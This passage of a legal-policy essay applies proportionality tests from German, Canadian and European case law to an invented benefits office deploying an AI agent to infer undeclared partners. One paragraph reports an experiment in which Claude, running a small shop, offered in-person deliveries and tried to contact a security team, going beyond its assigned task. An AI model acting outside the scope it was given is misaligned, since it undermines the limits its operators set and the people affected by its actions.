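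The United Kingdom lost because its retention was blanket and indiscriminate. Police could keep the material without a time limit, regardless of the suspect's age or how serious the alleged offence was. So the length of retention and the lack of distinctions between people affected how serious the interference was, much as they do in the German table.

*Satakunnan Markkinapörssi Oy and Satamedia Oy v. Finland* (2017) concerned income data that Finnish law made public. A newspaper published the taxable income of 1.2 million people, and its sister company offered the same data by text message. When the authorities stopped them from processing the data on this scale, both companies complained that this violated their freedom of expression. The Court rejected that complaint and held that people can rely on their right to private life even for neutral, public data if someone compiles and distributes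 it in a way that affects them.

The benefits office therefore cannot assume that an agent may freely collect social media posts just because they are public. The Finnish case is only partly comparable, though, because it concerned distribution to the public, and the office would keep its findings to itself.

In *OT* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice considered a case even closer to the example. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required certain officials to declare their interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and an authority published the declarations online. The Court held that publishing a partner's name fell under the strict rules for sensitive data in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, because the name can indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation. If the agent names a woman as the probable partner of a female recipient, the office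 has recorded a conclusion about the recipient's sexual orientation, even though it wanted to know only about household income.

Applied broadly, this ruling would make much ordinary data sensitive, because the experiments show that language models can infer a lot from it. The inference in *OT* was unusually short, from a partner's name to a person's sexual orientation. An office could reasonably treat data as sensitive only when its own tests show that the agent reliably draws a sensitive conclusion from it.

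### Whether merging databases is already an interference

In *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* ("Unconstitutional super-database"), Botta (2026) argues that the interference begins before software analyses the data, when police merge their databases into a permanent pool. Existing and planned German laws allow this, and the pool includes data on victims, witnesses and bystanders. Botta considers the merging a serious interference in its own right. The laws set no conditions for adding people's data to the pool and no limit on how long it stays there, and he concludes that they are unconstitutional for this reason alone.

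In his opinion on the Berlin bill, Botta adds that the judges of 2023 evidently had a different situation in mind, in which police merge data for a particular analysis. The judgment only partly supports this. It records that hessenDATA automatically copied three databases and regularly updated the copies, so the judges knew about a standing collection. They treated automatic copying as one factor that makes the analysis more serious, but did not decide whether the collection needed its own justification.

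Other rulings help Botta more. The Federal Constitutional Court (2013) had already held that authorities could not put data from phone and home surveillance into the counter-terrorism database without restrictions. In *S. and Marper*, keeping the data was an interference whether or not anyone searched it. Under the 2023 judgment, an analysis is also less serious if the matching takes seconds and has no consequences for people who don't match, but a permanent pool keeps those people's data available for the next search.

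Botta's argument is persuasive at least for people such as witnesses to a traffic accident. The strongest reply is that the police already store all these records, and nobody learns anything new until someone searches them. Merging the records can also have benefits. Arzt (2025) lists uniform data quality, simpler exchange and an end to duplicate records among the aims of P20, a German programme for a shared police data store. Better data could also make an analysis less intrusive by reducing errors. But these benefits do not explain why a witness should remain in a pool designed for finding suspects.

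The courts may soon have to decide, because constitutional complaints are pending against two of the laws passed since 2023 (Bäuerle 2026, *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*). In a complaint against Bavaria's law, the civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) argues that the interference is serious because the law hardly restricts the type and amount of data. Two opposition parties have also taken Berlin's new police law to the state's constitutional court (Glismann 2026, *Linke und Grüne ziehen vor den Verfassungsgerichtshof*).

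The benefits office does not have to wait for the outcome, because it can design the agent to avoid most of the problem. Its developers could leave the records in their five sources and let the agent request individual entries when it needs them. Copying all five into one search index would make the agent faster, but it would also create the kind of pool that Botta criticises. The developers would also have to delete the agent's notes after each case, because the notes would otherwise gradually become an unplanned merged database.

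### Grading the benefits office's sources

The office can use the factors to grade its five sources. The grades below are illustrative judgements about each source on its own, assuming the agent looks up one recipient at a time.

| Source | Main reasons | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit files | The office collected the data for the same task, and most of it concerns recipients themselves | Low, except for health details |
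| Population register | It covers every resident, but checking one address is simple matching | Low |
| Household water use | The utility needs the data for billing; it covers everyone in the home and can show habits over time | Medium |
| Parking permits | Most holders receive no benefits, and the agent has to go through a whole street to find one visitor | Medium |
| Public social media posts | The agent needs the internet, sees friends and children, may learn about health or religion, and can confuse people with the same name | High |

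Settings such as the level of detail in the data and the scope of a search can change how seriously an inference interferes with a right. An annual water total reveals little about how someone lives, while hourly readings can show when a household gets up and when it is away. A register lookup becomes more intrusive if the agent can list everyone who has ever lived at an address.

The office also has to grade each combination of sources in its inventory, as well as each source, because the grades do not add up in any simple way and the Court gave no formula for combining them. For example, water use and parking permits are each graded medium on their own, but together they may reveal that someone has begun spending the night.

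A search of all 50,000 recipients with all five sources would be at the serious end of nearly every row in the first table. The agent would run an open-ended search, take many steps without approval, read about thousands of people who receive no benefits, and produce assessments of named individuals. Even if it wrongly reported only 1% of the 49,000 recipients without an undeclared partner, it would put 490 people under suspicion.

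At the less serious end, a caseworker could ask the agent whether one recipient's declared address matches the register and get a yes or no answer. This would be a minor interference, and purpose limitation might be enough to justify it.

Most realistic uses lie in between. Suppose the caseworker names one recipient, approves each new source, keeps the agent off the internet and receives only a list of matching records. These settings lower the grade on at least five of the ten factors. But the Court also treats an interference as more serious if it reveals especially private information, and the records would still show who may be living with the recipient. The office should not grade this interference as minor, however carefully it configures the agent.

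## Stating the aim an inference may serve

The later steps of proportionality review all measure an inference against its aim, so a badly worded aim distorts each of them. If the benefits office in the invented example told its agent to "improve services", the agent could justify inferring almost anything about a recipient, because knowing that she is pregnant, in debt or about to separate might help some service reach her.

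### Too broad and too narrow

Canadian judges have often dealt with governments that overstate their aims. The best-known warning against this is in the Supreme Court of Canada's *RJR MacDonald Inc. v. Canada Attorney General* (1995), in which tobacco companies challenged a law that banned their advertising and required health warnings on packages. Protecting Canadians from the risks of smoking was plainly important, but Justice McLachlin pointed out that the law was only one part of a larger policy with that goal. The government had to justify the advertising ban itself, which aimed to stop advertising from persuading people in Canada to use tobacco.

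This narrower aim was still important enough to justify limiting free expression, but it made the later steps harder to pass. The law also banned tobacco logos on other products, and McLachlin saw no reason to think that a logo on a cigarette lighter would increase smoking. The complete advertising ban failed because the government offered no evidence that a partial ban would be less effective. Much of the expert evidence at trial concerned the general harm of tobacco, a larger problem than the one the law addressed. Similarly, the national cost of benefit fraud does little to show whether an office needs to know who parks in one woman's street.

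An aim can also be too narrow. *Frank v Canada* (2019) was about a rule that denied citizens a vote in federal elections after five years abroad. The government first defended the rule as fair to voters living in Canada, then argued on appeal that it preserved the "social contract" between citizens and lawmakers. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected the second aim as too vague to test the rule against. It was also circular, because preserving the contract meant limiting the vote to people who were sufficiently subject to Canadian law, which was what the rule did. The judges accepted fairness as an aim, but the rule failed at the necessity step. In its plain-language summary, the Supreme Court of Canada (2019) adds that there was no evidence of anyone ever complaining about non-residents voting.

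The benefits office would make the same mistake if it stated its aim as "identifying recipients with an undeclared partner". Inferring who has a partner would then serve the aim by definition, and the later steps would have nothing to test. The office's problem is that it pays some people the wrong amount because it has not counted a partner's income. If the aim is to correct those payments, the office can ask whether an inference helps, since a partner who earns nothing may make little difference to the amount. It can also ask whether a reminder letter would work as well.

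Saving money is a doubtful aim by itself. According to the Department of Justice Canada, the Supreme Court has not traditionally accepted cost or administrative convenience alone as a reason to limit a Charter right, although the Court accepted in 2004 that a fiscal crisis could be one. The Strasbourg list is broader because it includes a country's economic well-being. To satisfy both courts, an office would aim to pay people what the law entitles them to, and would not rely on the agent being cheaper than caseworkers.

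The office should also write the aim down before the agent starts. In *Frank*, the Court repeated its rule that a government must defend a law by the aim Parliament had when it passed the law, and may not invent a new one later. An agent makes it tempting to invent an aim later, because once it has found something interesting, somebody can usually think of a purpose the finding would serve.

### A step that measures seldom fail

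Courts will not necessarily correct a poorly worded aim. *Legitimate Aims, Illegitimate Aims and the E.Ct.H.R* (Orcan, 2022) counts at least 111 judgments up to November 2020 in which the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of the legitimate aim requirement. The Court had found more than 15,000 violations in total over about sixty years. In more than forty of the cases that failed on the aim, the government had not offered one. Judges have sometimes even supplied the aim themselves. In *Surikov v. Ukraine*, they found four legitimate aims for a government that had not commented on the question.

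Orcan argues that commentators underrate this step. About two thirds of the breaches date from the last ten years of the count, and the judges have become more willing to check whether a government really pursued the aim it gives. But they apply this stricter approach mainly to Southern and Eastern European states, and even there they do so inconsistently. The legal blog Strasbourg Observers (2026) describes a recent freedom of expression case against Georgia in which the Court avoided the question of aim altogether.

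German judges are also quick to accept an aim. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 20 April 2016* (2016) reviewed a law that let the Federal Criminal Police Office bug homes, search computers remotely and intercept calls to prevent terrorist attacks. The Court accepted the aim in one paragraph and, in the next, found the powers suitable and in principle necessary. It then found many of them partly unconstitutional, mostly because the law did not restrict them enough to pass the balancing step.

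German law relies heavily on purpose limitation to hold an authority to its aim. This principle governs what the authority may do with data it already has.

### How German purpose limitation works

The rules in the 2016 judgment start from the law that authorised the collection, which determines who may collect the data, for what purpose and under what conditions. At first, the authority may use the data only in the investigation for which it collected them. The legislature may allow other uses in two ways.

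One is further use for the same purpose, which requires the same authority to use the data for the same task and to protect the same legal interests, such as people's lives or the security of the state. Suppose the police tap a suspect's phone to prevent a bombing and hear about a second plot. They may use this as a lead without showing the level of danger the tap required. The Court reasoned that investigators cannot make sense of terrorist structures if formal rules determine which isolated facts they may consider.

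The other is a change in purpose, which needs its own justification. The Federal Constitutional Court asks whether the constitution would allow the state to collect the data again for the new purpose by comparably intrusive means, a test called hypothetical re-collection. For example, the police could not share the tapped calls with an office that collects parking fines, because no law could permit phone tapping for parking fines. They could probably share evidence of a planned murder. The new purpose must be about as important as the old one, but the evidence of danger can be weaker, as long as the data gives investigators a specific lead.

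This test replaced the Census judgment's test of whether the new use was "incompatible" with the original purpose. The newer test is easier to apply because judges compare how much is at stake. They do not apply it rigidly, so an authority may sometimes receive data it has no power to collect itself.

Stricter rules apply to data from bugged homes and remote computer searches because these methods are so intrusive. The police may use such data again, even for the original purpose, only if there is the same kind of danger that was required to collect it, so they may not use it merely as a lead.

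The Court also struck down a clause that let the police office reuse data to protect witnesses and other people. The judges found the clause too unspecific because it referred only to the office's general tasks, without any restriction. An aim such as "improve services" has the same defect. Parliament rewrote the Act in 2017 to implement the ruling, but the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024) found parts of the new version unconstitutional too, including a power to retain data. Even a legislature with detailed instructions can find it hard to turn these principles into rules.

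### Adapting the rules to inferences

The benefits office can use its own files to check benefit payments without changing the files' purpose. A utility collected the water readings for billing, so using them to check benefits does change their purpose. This use would probably still pass the re-collection test, because reading a meter is a mild intrusion and a law could let the office ask for the readings.

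This result is too lenient. The Court developed the test for data from intrusive surveillance, where the collection itself causes much of the harm. The agent intrudes mainly through what it concludes. The office could therefore go further than the Court and apply the test to the conclusion, by asking whether it could lawfully collect the same fact directly by comparably intrusive means. It already asks recipients whether they live with a partner, but working out how a woman spends her evenings from water and parking records is closer to posting an inspector outside her door, which would need a much better reason than a question on a form. The office has no reason to ask whether she is pregnant when it checks for a partner's income, so the agent should not infer that either.

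The rule on further use is also too loose for an agent. Checking payments to all 50,000 recipients is a single task, so the agent could use what it learned about one recipient in every other case. A man whose parking permit came up in one woman's case could become a lead in her neighbour's. The office would do better to keep to the Court's starting point and limit use of the data to the individual case.

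### Writing a task statement

The office can set these limits in a task statement that the agent receives with each assignment. The table compares a bad statement with a better one for the invented example.

| Element | Bad version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Improve services and protect public money | Correct one named recipient's payment if it is wrong because the office has not counted a partner's income |
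| Permitted questions | Anything relevant to eligibility | Does another adult live at her declared address, and since when? Has she already declared this person? |
| People covered | Recipients and anyone connected to them | The recipient, and any adult whom a record places at her address; for that adult, only name, address and dates |
| End date | Until further notice | Thirty days after the start, or the day of the decision if that is earlier |
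| Source label | None | Every record shows who collected it, when and for what purpose, and in which case the agent may use it |

The purpose can mention a broader goal, such as paying all recipients correctly. The Department of Justice Canada notes that it may help to state an overarching objective alongside narrower ones. But the office should test each inference against the narrow purpose, because almost any check on any recipient would serve the broader goal.

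The list of questions is needed because an agent can learn a great deal incidentally while pursuing a proper purpose. The office can compare the list with its inventory of what the agent can infer. If the records needed for the partner check also reveal pregnancies, the statement should forbid the agent from reporting or storing that information. If the agent notices signs of an undeclared job, which could also make the payment wrong, a caseworker might open a new task with its own statement, but the agent should not pursue the matter under the old one.

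Because of the limit on people covered, the office might miss some undeclared partners. To find the man with the parking permit, the agent would have to search the permits of everyone in the street, which the better statement does not allow. The German judges accepted a similar drawback in 2016, when they held that deeply intrusive surveillance may extend to a target's contacts only under very restrictive conditions.

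The end date prevents a check on one payment from turning into permanent monitoring. It should apply to the agent's notes as well as its access.

Source labels are useful only if they stay attached when the agent combines records. Suppose the agent concludes from the register and the water readings that a second adult has moved in. If its report gives only the conclusion, the next official cannot tell that it came partly from billing data. The conclusion should carry the labels of both sources and be subject to the stricter of their restrictions. Similarly, under German law, the strict rules for data from a bugged home continue to apply however often the police reuse it. Software can enforce some of this, but the office first has to decide what each label permits.

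### Agents without a fixed purpose

One might object that a statement like this suits a conventional program better than an agent. A general-purpose agent can check an address and later draft a budget, and it often discovers which data it needs only while working. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) make a related criticism of the EU's AI Act, arguing that it tacitly assumes that developers can define a system's bounds at deployment and that the system's risks then stay fairly stable. Both assumptions become less reliable when an agent plans its own steps.

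Purpose limitation allows a tool to serve more than one purpose. A detective may investigate a burglary one week and a kidnapping the next, and the 2016 judgment ties the data to the particular investigation. The office can likewise fix the purpose for each task. It does not have to predict every record the agent will need, because the statement lists questions and people, and the agent can ask a caseworker if it needs to go beyond them. If the agent divides the work among other agents, each should receive the same limits.

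This reply depends on the agent staying within its task, which a written statement cannot guarantee. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. The instructions covered stock, prices and profit, but Claude at one point offered to deliver products in person and then tried to contact the company's security team. Newer models ran the shop better but still made costly mistakes.

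The reply is also most convincing when work divides naturally into cases, as in a benefits office. It is less convincing for an assistant that reads someone's messages all day or a company that wants one agent for all its customer data, although Canadian privacy law limits companies' purposes too.

The benefits office could still get around the method by generating 50,000 narrow statements, one for each recipient, and running all the tasks overnight. Each statement might look proper, but together they would amount to a search of every recipient. The office should therefore treat a batch of similar tasks as one measure with a single stated aim, and apply the remaining steps to the whole batch.

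## Testing whether an inference serves the aim

*R v Oakes*, the case behind Canada's proportionality test, was about an inference. Police found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil and $619.45 in cash, according to the legal magazine LawNow. Under section 8 of the Narcotic Control Act, anyone caught with drugs had to prove that they did not intend to traffic in them, or face a possible life sentence. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down the section in 1986. People who have a very small quantity of a drug may well intend to use it themselves, and the judges thought it irrational to infer an intent to traffic from possession alone.

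The drug law failed at suitability, the step where judges test whether a measure can further its aim. An inference about a benefits recipient can help correct her payment only if the evidence supports it, so the benefits office has to apply the same test to its agent's inferences.

### A low bar in Canada and Germany

Very few laws have failed this step since. Carissima Mathen's *Rational Connections* (2012) describes how quickly the Supreme Court retreated from the strict approach of *Oakes*. One of her examples, *R v Downey* (1992), is close to the benefits office's problem. The law presumed that anyone who lived with a sex worker, or was habitually in her company, was living off her earnings. Four of the seven judges upheld it, partly because it allowed prosecutions without the testimony of frightened witnesses. Justice McLachlin dissented, arguing that proof of the first fact had to make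 the second "likely", and that many innocent people live or spend time with sex workers.

Since 1994, a presumption has passed the suitability step if it is a logical way of achieving the law's aim. Judges consider later in the test whether one fact follows from the other. The Court calls the suitability step "not particularly onerous", according to the Department of Justice Canada, and a government need only show that it is reasonable to suppose the measure may help. The law in *Oakes* might therefore pass this step today and fail at a later one.

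The German test is about as easy to pass. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, police across Germany searched for "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until they strike. They looked for men aged 18 to 40 who were or had been students, were Muslim, and came from certain countries. A Moroccan student challenged the search in North Rhine-Westphalia. His case led to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006), which records what happened to the data.

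| Stage of the search in North Rhine-Westphalia | Number |
|---|---|
| Records the police obtained | 5,233,721 |
| Records that matched the criteria | 11,004 |
| Matches later found not to fit the court order, for example because the person was a woman | 1,185 |
| People whom police also found in other databases, such as lists of pilots | 816 |
| Cases the police examined more closely | 72 |
| People against whom the police took further measures | 8 |
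| Prosecutions resulting from those measures | 0 |

Together, the states sent 31,988 records to a federal database. The Court knew of no case in which the search had exposed a sleeper. The Federal Criminal Police Office replied that even a small chance of preventing an attack justified the effort, and that the search had given investigators useful leads.

The Court nevertheless found this kind of search suitable. A measure only has to help achieve its purpose, and it can do this even if it affects a great many people and yields useful intelligence in relatively few cases. The Court upheld the statute but found the orders authorising the search unconstitutional, because the lower courts had relied on a general threat of terrorism. They should have required a specific danger, meaning facts that make harm sufficiently likely in the foreseeable future. That requirement comes from the balancing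 step, where a measure's chances of success also count.

The benefits office can test its agent before using it, so it should hold itself to a higher standard than judges apply to legislatures.

### Why most of the agent's flags would be wrong

Suppose, for illustration, that tests show the agent finds 80% of recipients with an undeclared partner and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 800 of the 1,000 recipients with an undeclared partner and 2,450 of the other 49,000. Only 800 of its 3,250 flags, or 24.6%, would be correct.

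The share of flags that are correct is *sp / (sp + f(1 − p))*, where *s* is the share of real cases the agent finds, *f* is the share of other people it wrongly flags, and *p* is the prevalence, or the share of people in the group it checks who have undeclared partners. In the table, *s* and *f* stay the same and only *p* changes.

| Prevalence | Correct flags per 50,000 people | Wrong flags per 50,000 people | Share of flags that are correct |
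|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20,000 | 1,250 | 94.1% |
| 20% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80.0% |
| 2% | 800 | 2,450 | 24.6% |
| 0.1% | 40 | 2,498 | 1.6% |

The top row could describe a test in which half the volunteers have a partner, and the 2% row could describe a search of all 50,000 recipients.

Even at a prevalence of 2%, a flag raises the probability of an undeclared partner to almost 25%. A German court would probably find the search suitable for that reason, although about three of every four people flagged would have done nothing wrong.

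The 20% row could describe recipients the office already has some reason to doubt, such as a returned letter. The German requirement of specific facts therefore also has a statistical benefit, because it tends to raise prevalence before the search begins. The 80% is only reliable if the agent makes errors at the same rate in this group as in others. If the agent also treats the returned letter as evidence, it counts the same fact twice and the figure will be too high.

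### The EU ruling on passenger data

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a system with an even higher share of false matches. Under an EU directive, national authorities check airline booking data against police databases and against profiles intended to reveal unknown terrorists and serious criminals. The automated analysis was wrong about five out of six people it flagged, according to European Commission figures the court cited. About 17% of its matches were therefore correct, compared with 24.6% of the agent's.

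In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, the digital rights network EDRi considers this ample evidence that the analysis is unsuitable. The Court disagreed and upheld the directive, though it narrowed the powers. It accepted that a high rate of false matches could undermine the system's suitability, but held that this essentially depends on whether officials check the matches properly. States must give these officials clear rules, and their findings take precedence over the software's. The profiles must include circumstances that count against suspicion as well as for it. The Court also banned self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention or review. Lawyers still debate how far this ban extends, but an agent that picks its own clues in each case would risk breaching it.

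The Court did not say how many false matches would be too many. *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Thönnes and Vavoula, 2023) criticises the Court for never addressing the base rate, even though the issue came up at the hearing. When authorities look for a handful of offenders among hundreds of millions of passengers, very high rates of false matches are almost inevitable. Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that officials who face thousands of false matches can review them meaningfully. They also warn that reviewers may be quicker to accept results that fit their own stereotypes.

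At two hours per case, one caseworker would need about four years to review the 3,250 flags, so a small team at the benefits office could finish in a year. But a caseworker who looks at the same water readings and parking permits has little new information to help distinguish the 800 correct flags from the 2,450 wrong ones. A useful review would need an independent fact, which the office can often get only by asking the recipient. The office also cannot assume that a court would accept so many errors in its case, because the directive is meant to fight terrorism and serious crime.

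### Accurate about the wrong thing

So far, a flag has counted as correct if it finds an undeclared partner. The office's aim is narrower. It wants to correct payments that are wrong because it has not counted a partner's income. A model can predict one thing accurately without measuring what an organisation cares about.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe an employer whose model predicts how long applicants would stay in a job. The predictions may be good, but the employer makes a mistake if it treats a low score as a sign of poor diligence, because people also leave bad working conditions or find better jobs. Mukundan and colleagues would have organisations establish three kinds of validity:

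- Construct validity means that the output measures what its name suggests.
- Internal validity means that the evidence supports the claimed relationship in the setting studied, and that the result does not come from, say, a quirk in how someone recorded the data.
- External validity means that the result also holds for the people and circumstances in which the organisation will use it.

The benefits office's main problem is construct validity. Water readings and register entries may show that a second adult lives at an address, but the office can correct a payment only if that adult is the claimant's partner and earns enough to change the amount. If a quarter of the 800 partners the agent finds earn too little to change the payment, only 600 of the 3,250 flags, or 18.5%, would lead to a correction.

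More data of the same kind may not help. Let *o* be the pattern in the records and *z* the relationship between two adults at an address. The records show how common each pattern is, *p(o)*, but not how likely each relationship is given the pattern, *q(z | o)*. Any choice of *q* gives a joint distribution *p(o)q(z | o)* that fits the records equally well. If couples and flatmates produce the same patterns, the office can't distinguish them by collecting another year of water readings. It needs data on people whose relationships it already knows, like the volunteers in its test, or a good independent reason to rule out one of the explanations.

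The requirement is demanding, but some inferences meet it. Mukundan and colleagues note that software can detect a diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, where the disease produces visible changes. At the other extreme, the EU's AI Act prohibits systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. One of the act's recitals mentions the scientific limitations of such systems.

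### A right to reasonable inferences

In 2019 the Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences". Before drawing a high-risk inference, organisations would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable. In a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, Wachter and Mittelstadt also call for minimum testing thresholds before and after deployment, though they don't specify figures.

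The philosophical paper *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* defends a principle that would remove much of the basis for such a right. Under this "Inference Principle", someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. The German court's 2023 judgment on police software suggests otherwise, at least for the state. The principle doesn't address unreliable inferences. A woman who loses her payments because her brother parks in her street has good reason to complain, even if no one violated her privacy.

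An agent may draw dozens of small inferences in a single case, and nobody could justify each one in advance. The office could instead justify each type of conclusion that the agent may report.

Mukundan and colleagues build on the proposal but do not think statistical reliability is enough. They want institutions to prepare a "Validity Case" for each consequential claim that states the claim, the evidence for it, and the people and uses to which it applies. If the evidence proved too weak, the institution would have to narrow or withdraw the claim, gather more evidence, or reconsider its past decisions.

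They derive this duty from *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised a fundamental right to privacy, though they acknowledge that this extends the judgment. Their most useful idea for proportionality review is that a benefit that depends on an inference should count only as far as the evidence supports the inference. Under this rule, the benefits office could not make up for a weak inference by citing the cost of fraud.

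### A pass mark for the benefits office

None of these rulings or proposals sets a numerical threshold, so the office has to choose one. McLachlin's standard in *Downey* is a sensible starting point because it requires the conclusion to be likely. The office could allow the agent to report a type of conclusion only if tests show that more than half of such reports would be correct among the people it will actually check. A report would count as correct only if the payment was wrong for the reason given in the task statement.

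A search of all 50,000 recipients would fail by a wide margin, with only 18.5% of its flags useful. To pass while still finding 800 partners, the agent would have to wrongly flag fewer than 400 of the 49,000 other recipients, or about 0.8% instead of 5%. At exactly 400, the search would produce 600 useful flags and 600 useless ones, including the 200 partners who earn too little.

Proving such a low error rate takes a fairly large test. As a rule of thumb, if the agent makes no errors on *n* people, the office can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. The office would therefore need about 370 volunteers who have no undeclared partner, and the agent could not wrongly flag any of them.

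The same agent would pass in the group with 20% prevalence. Even if a quarter of the partners it found there earned too little to change the payment, 60% of its flags would lead to a corrected payment.

The office should also test whether each source improves the results. If the agent does just as well without the parking permits, opening them does not serve the aim, and the agent should lose access to them.

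The rule would exclude conclusions that nobody can check, such as a conclusion that a recipient is dishonest or plans to move in with someone. It would also exclude conclusions the office has tested only on a different kind of recipient.

One could argue that this is too strict, since doctors use screening tests even when most positive results are wrong and rely on a second test to settle the matter. The office might likewise allow weaker flags if they led only to a friendly letter asking the recipient to confirm who lives with her, though it could send that letter without using the agent at all. Even a type of conclusion that passes may be wrong almost half the time, so a flag alone should never be enough to cut someone's payments.

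## Looking for a less intrusive way

An agent that passes the suitability step may still read far more than it needs. The third step, necessity, is to compare the agent with other ways of reaching the same aim and reject it if a less intrusive one would work. The benefits office therefore has to decide what to compare its agent with, and how many undeclared partners an alternative may miss and still count as working. German, Canadian and Strasbourg judges would give different answers to the second question.

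### How good the alternative has to be

German courts set the strictest standard for an alternative, which must be both less intrusive and equally effective. A measure therefore passes if every less intrusive option works even slightly less well. The full count in the Census judgment passed because sample surveys were less accurate and using the existing registers was no less intrusive.

Canadian courts demand less. The leading authority is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009). Alberta had put photographs on driving licences since 1974 but exempted people who objected on religious grounds. In 2003 it ended the exemption and began to store every driver's photograph in a facial recognition database, so that nobody could hold two licences under different names. The Hutterites of the Wilson Colony, a rural religious community, believed that the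 Second Commandment forbade them from willingly having their pictures taken.

The province offered to let the colony's members drive without carrying a photograph, but they would still have had to be photographed. The colony asked for licences without photographs, marked "Not to be used for identification purposes". Chief Justice McLachlin wrote for the majority that an alternative need not serve the aim to exactly the same degree as the challenged law, as long as it achieves the aim "in a real and substantial manner". She also warned judges not to accept an aim so exacting that no alternative could match it. But she gave the legislature some leeway to choose among reasonable alternatives.

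The colony lost by four votes to three. The majority thought that a fraudster could take over the identity of any driver missing from the database, so an exemption would significantly compromise the aim. Justice Abella replied in dissent that the exemption had existed for 29 years without evidence of harm, and that more than 700,000 Albertans had no licence and were missing from the database anyway. McLachlin considered the comparison with unlicensed Albertans wrong because the province wanted to protect its licensing system, not stop all identity theft.

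The wording of the aim largely settled the case. According to the case summary by the University of Toronto's Asper Centre, no less intrusive alternative existed because the government wanted photographs of all drivers. Similarly, if the benefits office aimed to find every undeclared partner, it could call any source necessary if that source exposed one more. With the narrower aim of correcting payments, it has to consider less intrusive alternatives that miss a few partners.

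The European Court of Human Rights does not always look for the least restrictive means. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), an animal rights group wanted to broadcast an advertisement about the ill-treatment of captive primates, but British law banned paid political advertising on television and radio. The Court upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. The legal commentator Lewis notes that this decision departed from the Court's recent case law on such advertising.

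The group argued that the central question was whether less restrictive rules were possible. According to *Case Law Strasbourg Animal Defenders v UK* (O Fathaigh, 2013), the judges instead asked whether Parliament had stayed within its margin of appreciation when it chose a general rule. They considered how Parliament and the British courts had reviewed the need for the ban, and whether a looser rule would invite abuse. An office that has never tested its agent with fewer sources could not cite such a review. The case also concerned free expression rather than private life, so it offers the office little support.

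### The tolerance

The difference between the German and Canadian standards can be written as a single number. Let each option *m* be a set of data sources together with a method of using them. *U(m)* is how useful the option is, such as the number of undeclared partners it finds, and *I(m)* is how intrusive it is. If the most useful option scores *u*, the necessity step chooses the option with the lowest *I(m)* among those for which

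*U(m) ≥ u − t*

The tolerance *t* is the amount of usefulness the office must give up for privacy. It is zero under the German standard and more than zero under the Canadian one, though the Canadian phrase "real and substantial" leaves the amount undefined. Justice LeBel, who also dissented in *Hutterian Brethren*, complained that the phrase's practical meaning was not as clear as one could wish.

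No formula can set *t*, because it depends on how much a missed partner matters compared with the privacy of the people whose records the agent reads. That comparison sounds like balancing, and the judges disagreed about whether balancing belongs in the necessity step. McLachlin wanted to keep the steps separate. She wrote that if no alternative reasonably satisfies the aim, a court should admit this and go on to the final balancing instead of quietly lowering the aim. LeBel thought courts should ask during the necessity step how fully the government ought to achieve its aim. He doubted that an alternative could ever meet the "real and substantial" test unless the court lowered the aim somewhat.

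LeBel seems right that any tolerance above zero involves some balancing. The office can at least constrain that balancing by setting *t* before it sees any test results, so that it can't pick whichever figure favors the option it already prefers.

The tolerance may also help explain why Canadian and German cases tend to be decided at different steps. McLachlin cited the constitutional scholar Peter Hogg, who could not find any Canadian case decided by the final balancing. Hogg believed that litigation under section 1 centers on the necessity step. The Department of Justice Canada now lists *R v K.R.J.* (2016) as the only case in which a measure passed the first three steps and failed the last.

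The German data cases discussed so far show the opposite pattern. The orders for the search for sleepers after the 2001 attacks, many of the federal police powers in the 2016 judgment and the precautionary use of police software in the 2023 judgment all failed at balancing. These are only a few cases, but the pattern makes sense. If the necessity step eliminates a measure only when an alternative is just as effective, most measures will survive it, and courts will have to rely more on balancing to limit them.

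### What research on data minimisation can measure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to process only the personal data they need for their purpose. Computer scientists have turned this principle, called data minimisation, into nearly the same formula.

An early example is *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020), which used film ratings from about 2,500 people and hid most of some users' ratings from two recommendation systems. When the better system received only 15 randomly chosen ratings from each of these users, about a fifth of those available, its typical error rose from 0.818 to 0.828 stars on a five-star scale. This result makes data minimisation look slightly more effective than it is, because most people give middling ratings that are easy to predict, and the system still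 had all the other users' ratings.

Although the average loss was small, some individuals had substantial losses. Biega and colleagues therefore distinguish a rule that keeps the average loss within the tolerance from a stricter one that keeps every user's loss within it. The stricter rule usually requires more data. The benefits office faces the same choice, because an option with a low average error rate could still wrongly flag most of the recipients who share a flat. The office should check each option's error rate separately for groups like this one.

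Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, show that the amount of data a model needs depends heavily on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. They removed individual entries from a bank's marketing data on 11,162 customers, so that a model might learn from one customer's age and another's account balance. They could train the model on 18.75% of the data if they accepted a 2% drop in accuracy, and on 6.25% if they accepted a 5% drop.

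Two of their other results cause problems for the legal test. First, they ran the same method five times, and no two of the reduced datasets shared more than about 26% of their entries. Many different small datasets would therefore be enough, so an official who calls a particular record necessary may be able to show only that the office needed some record of that kind.

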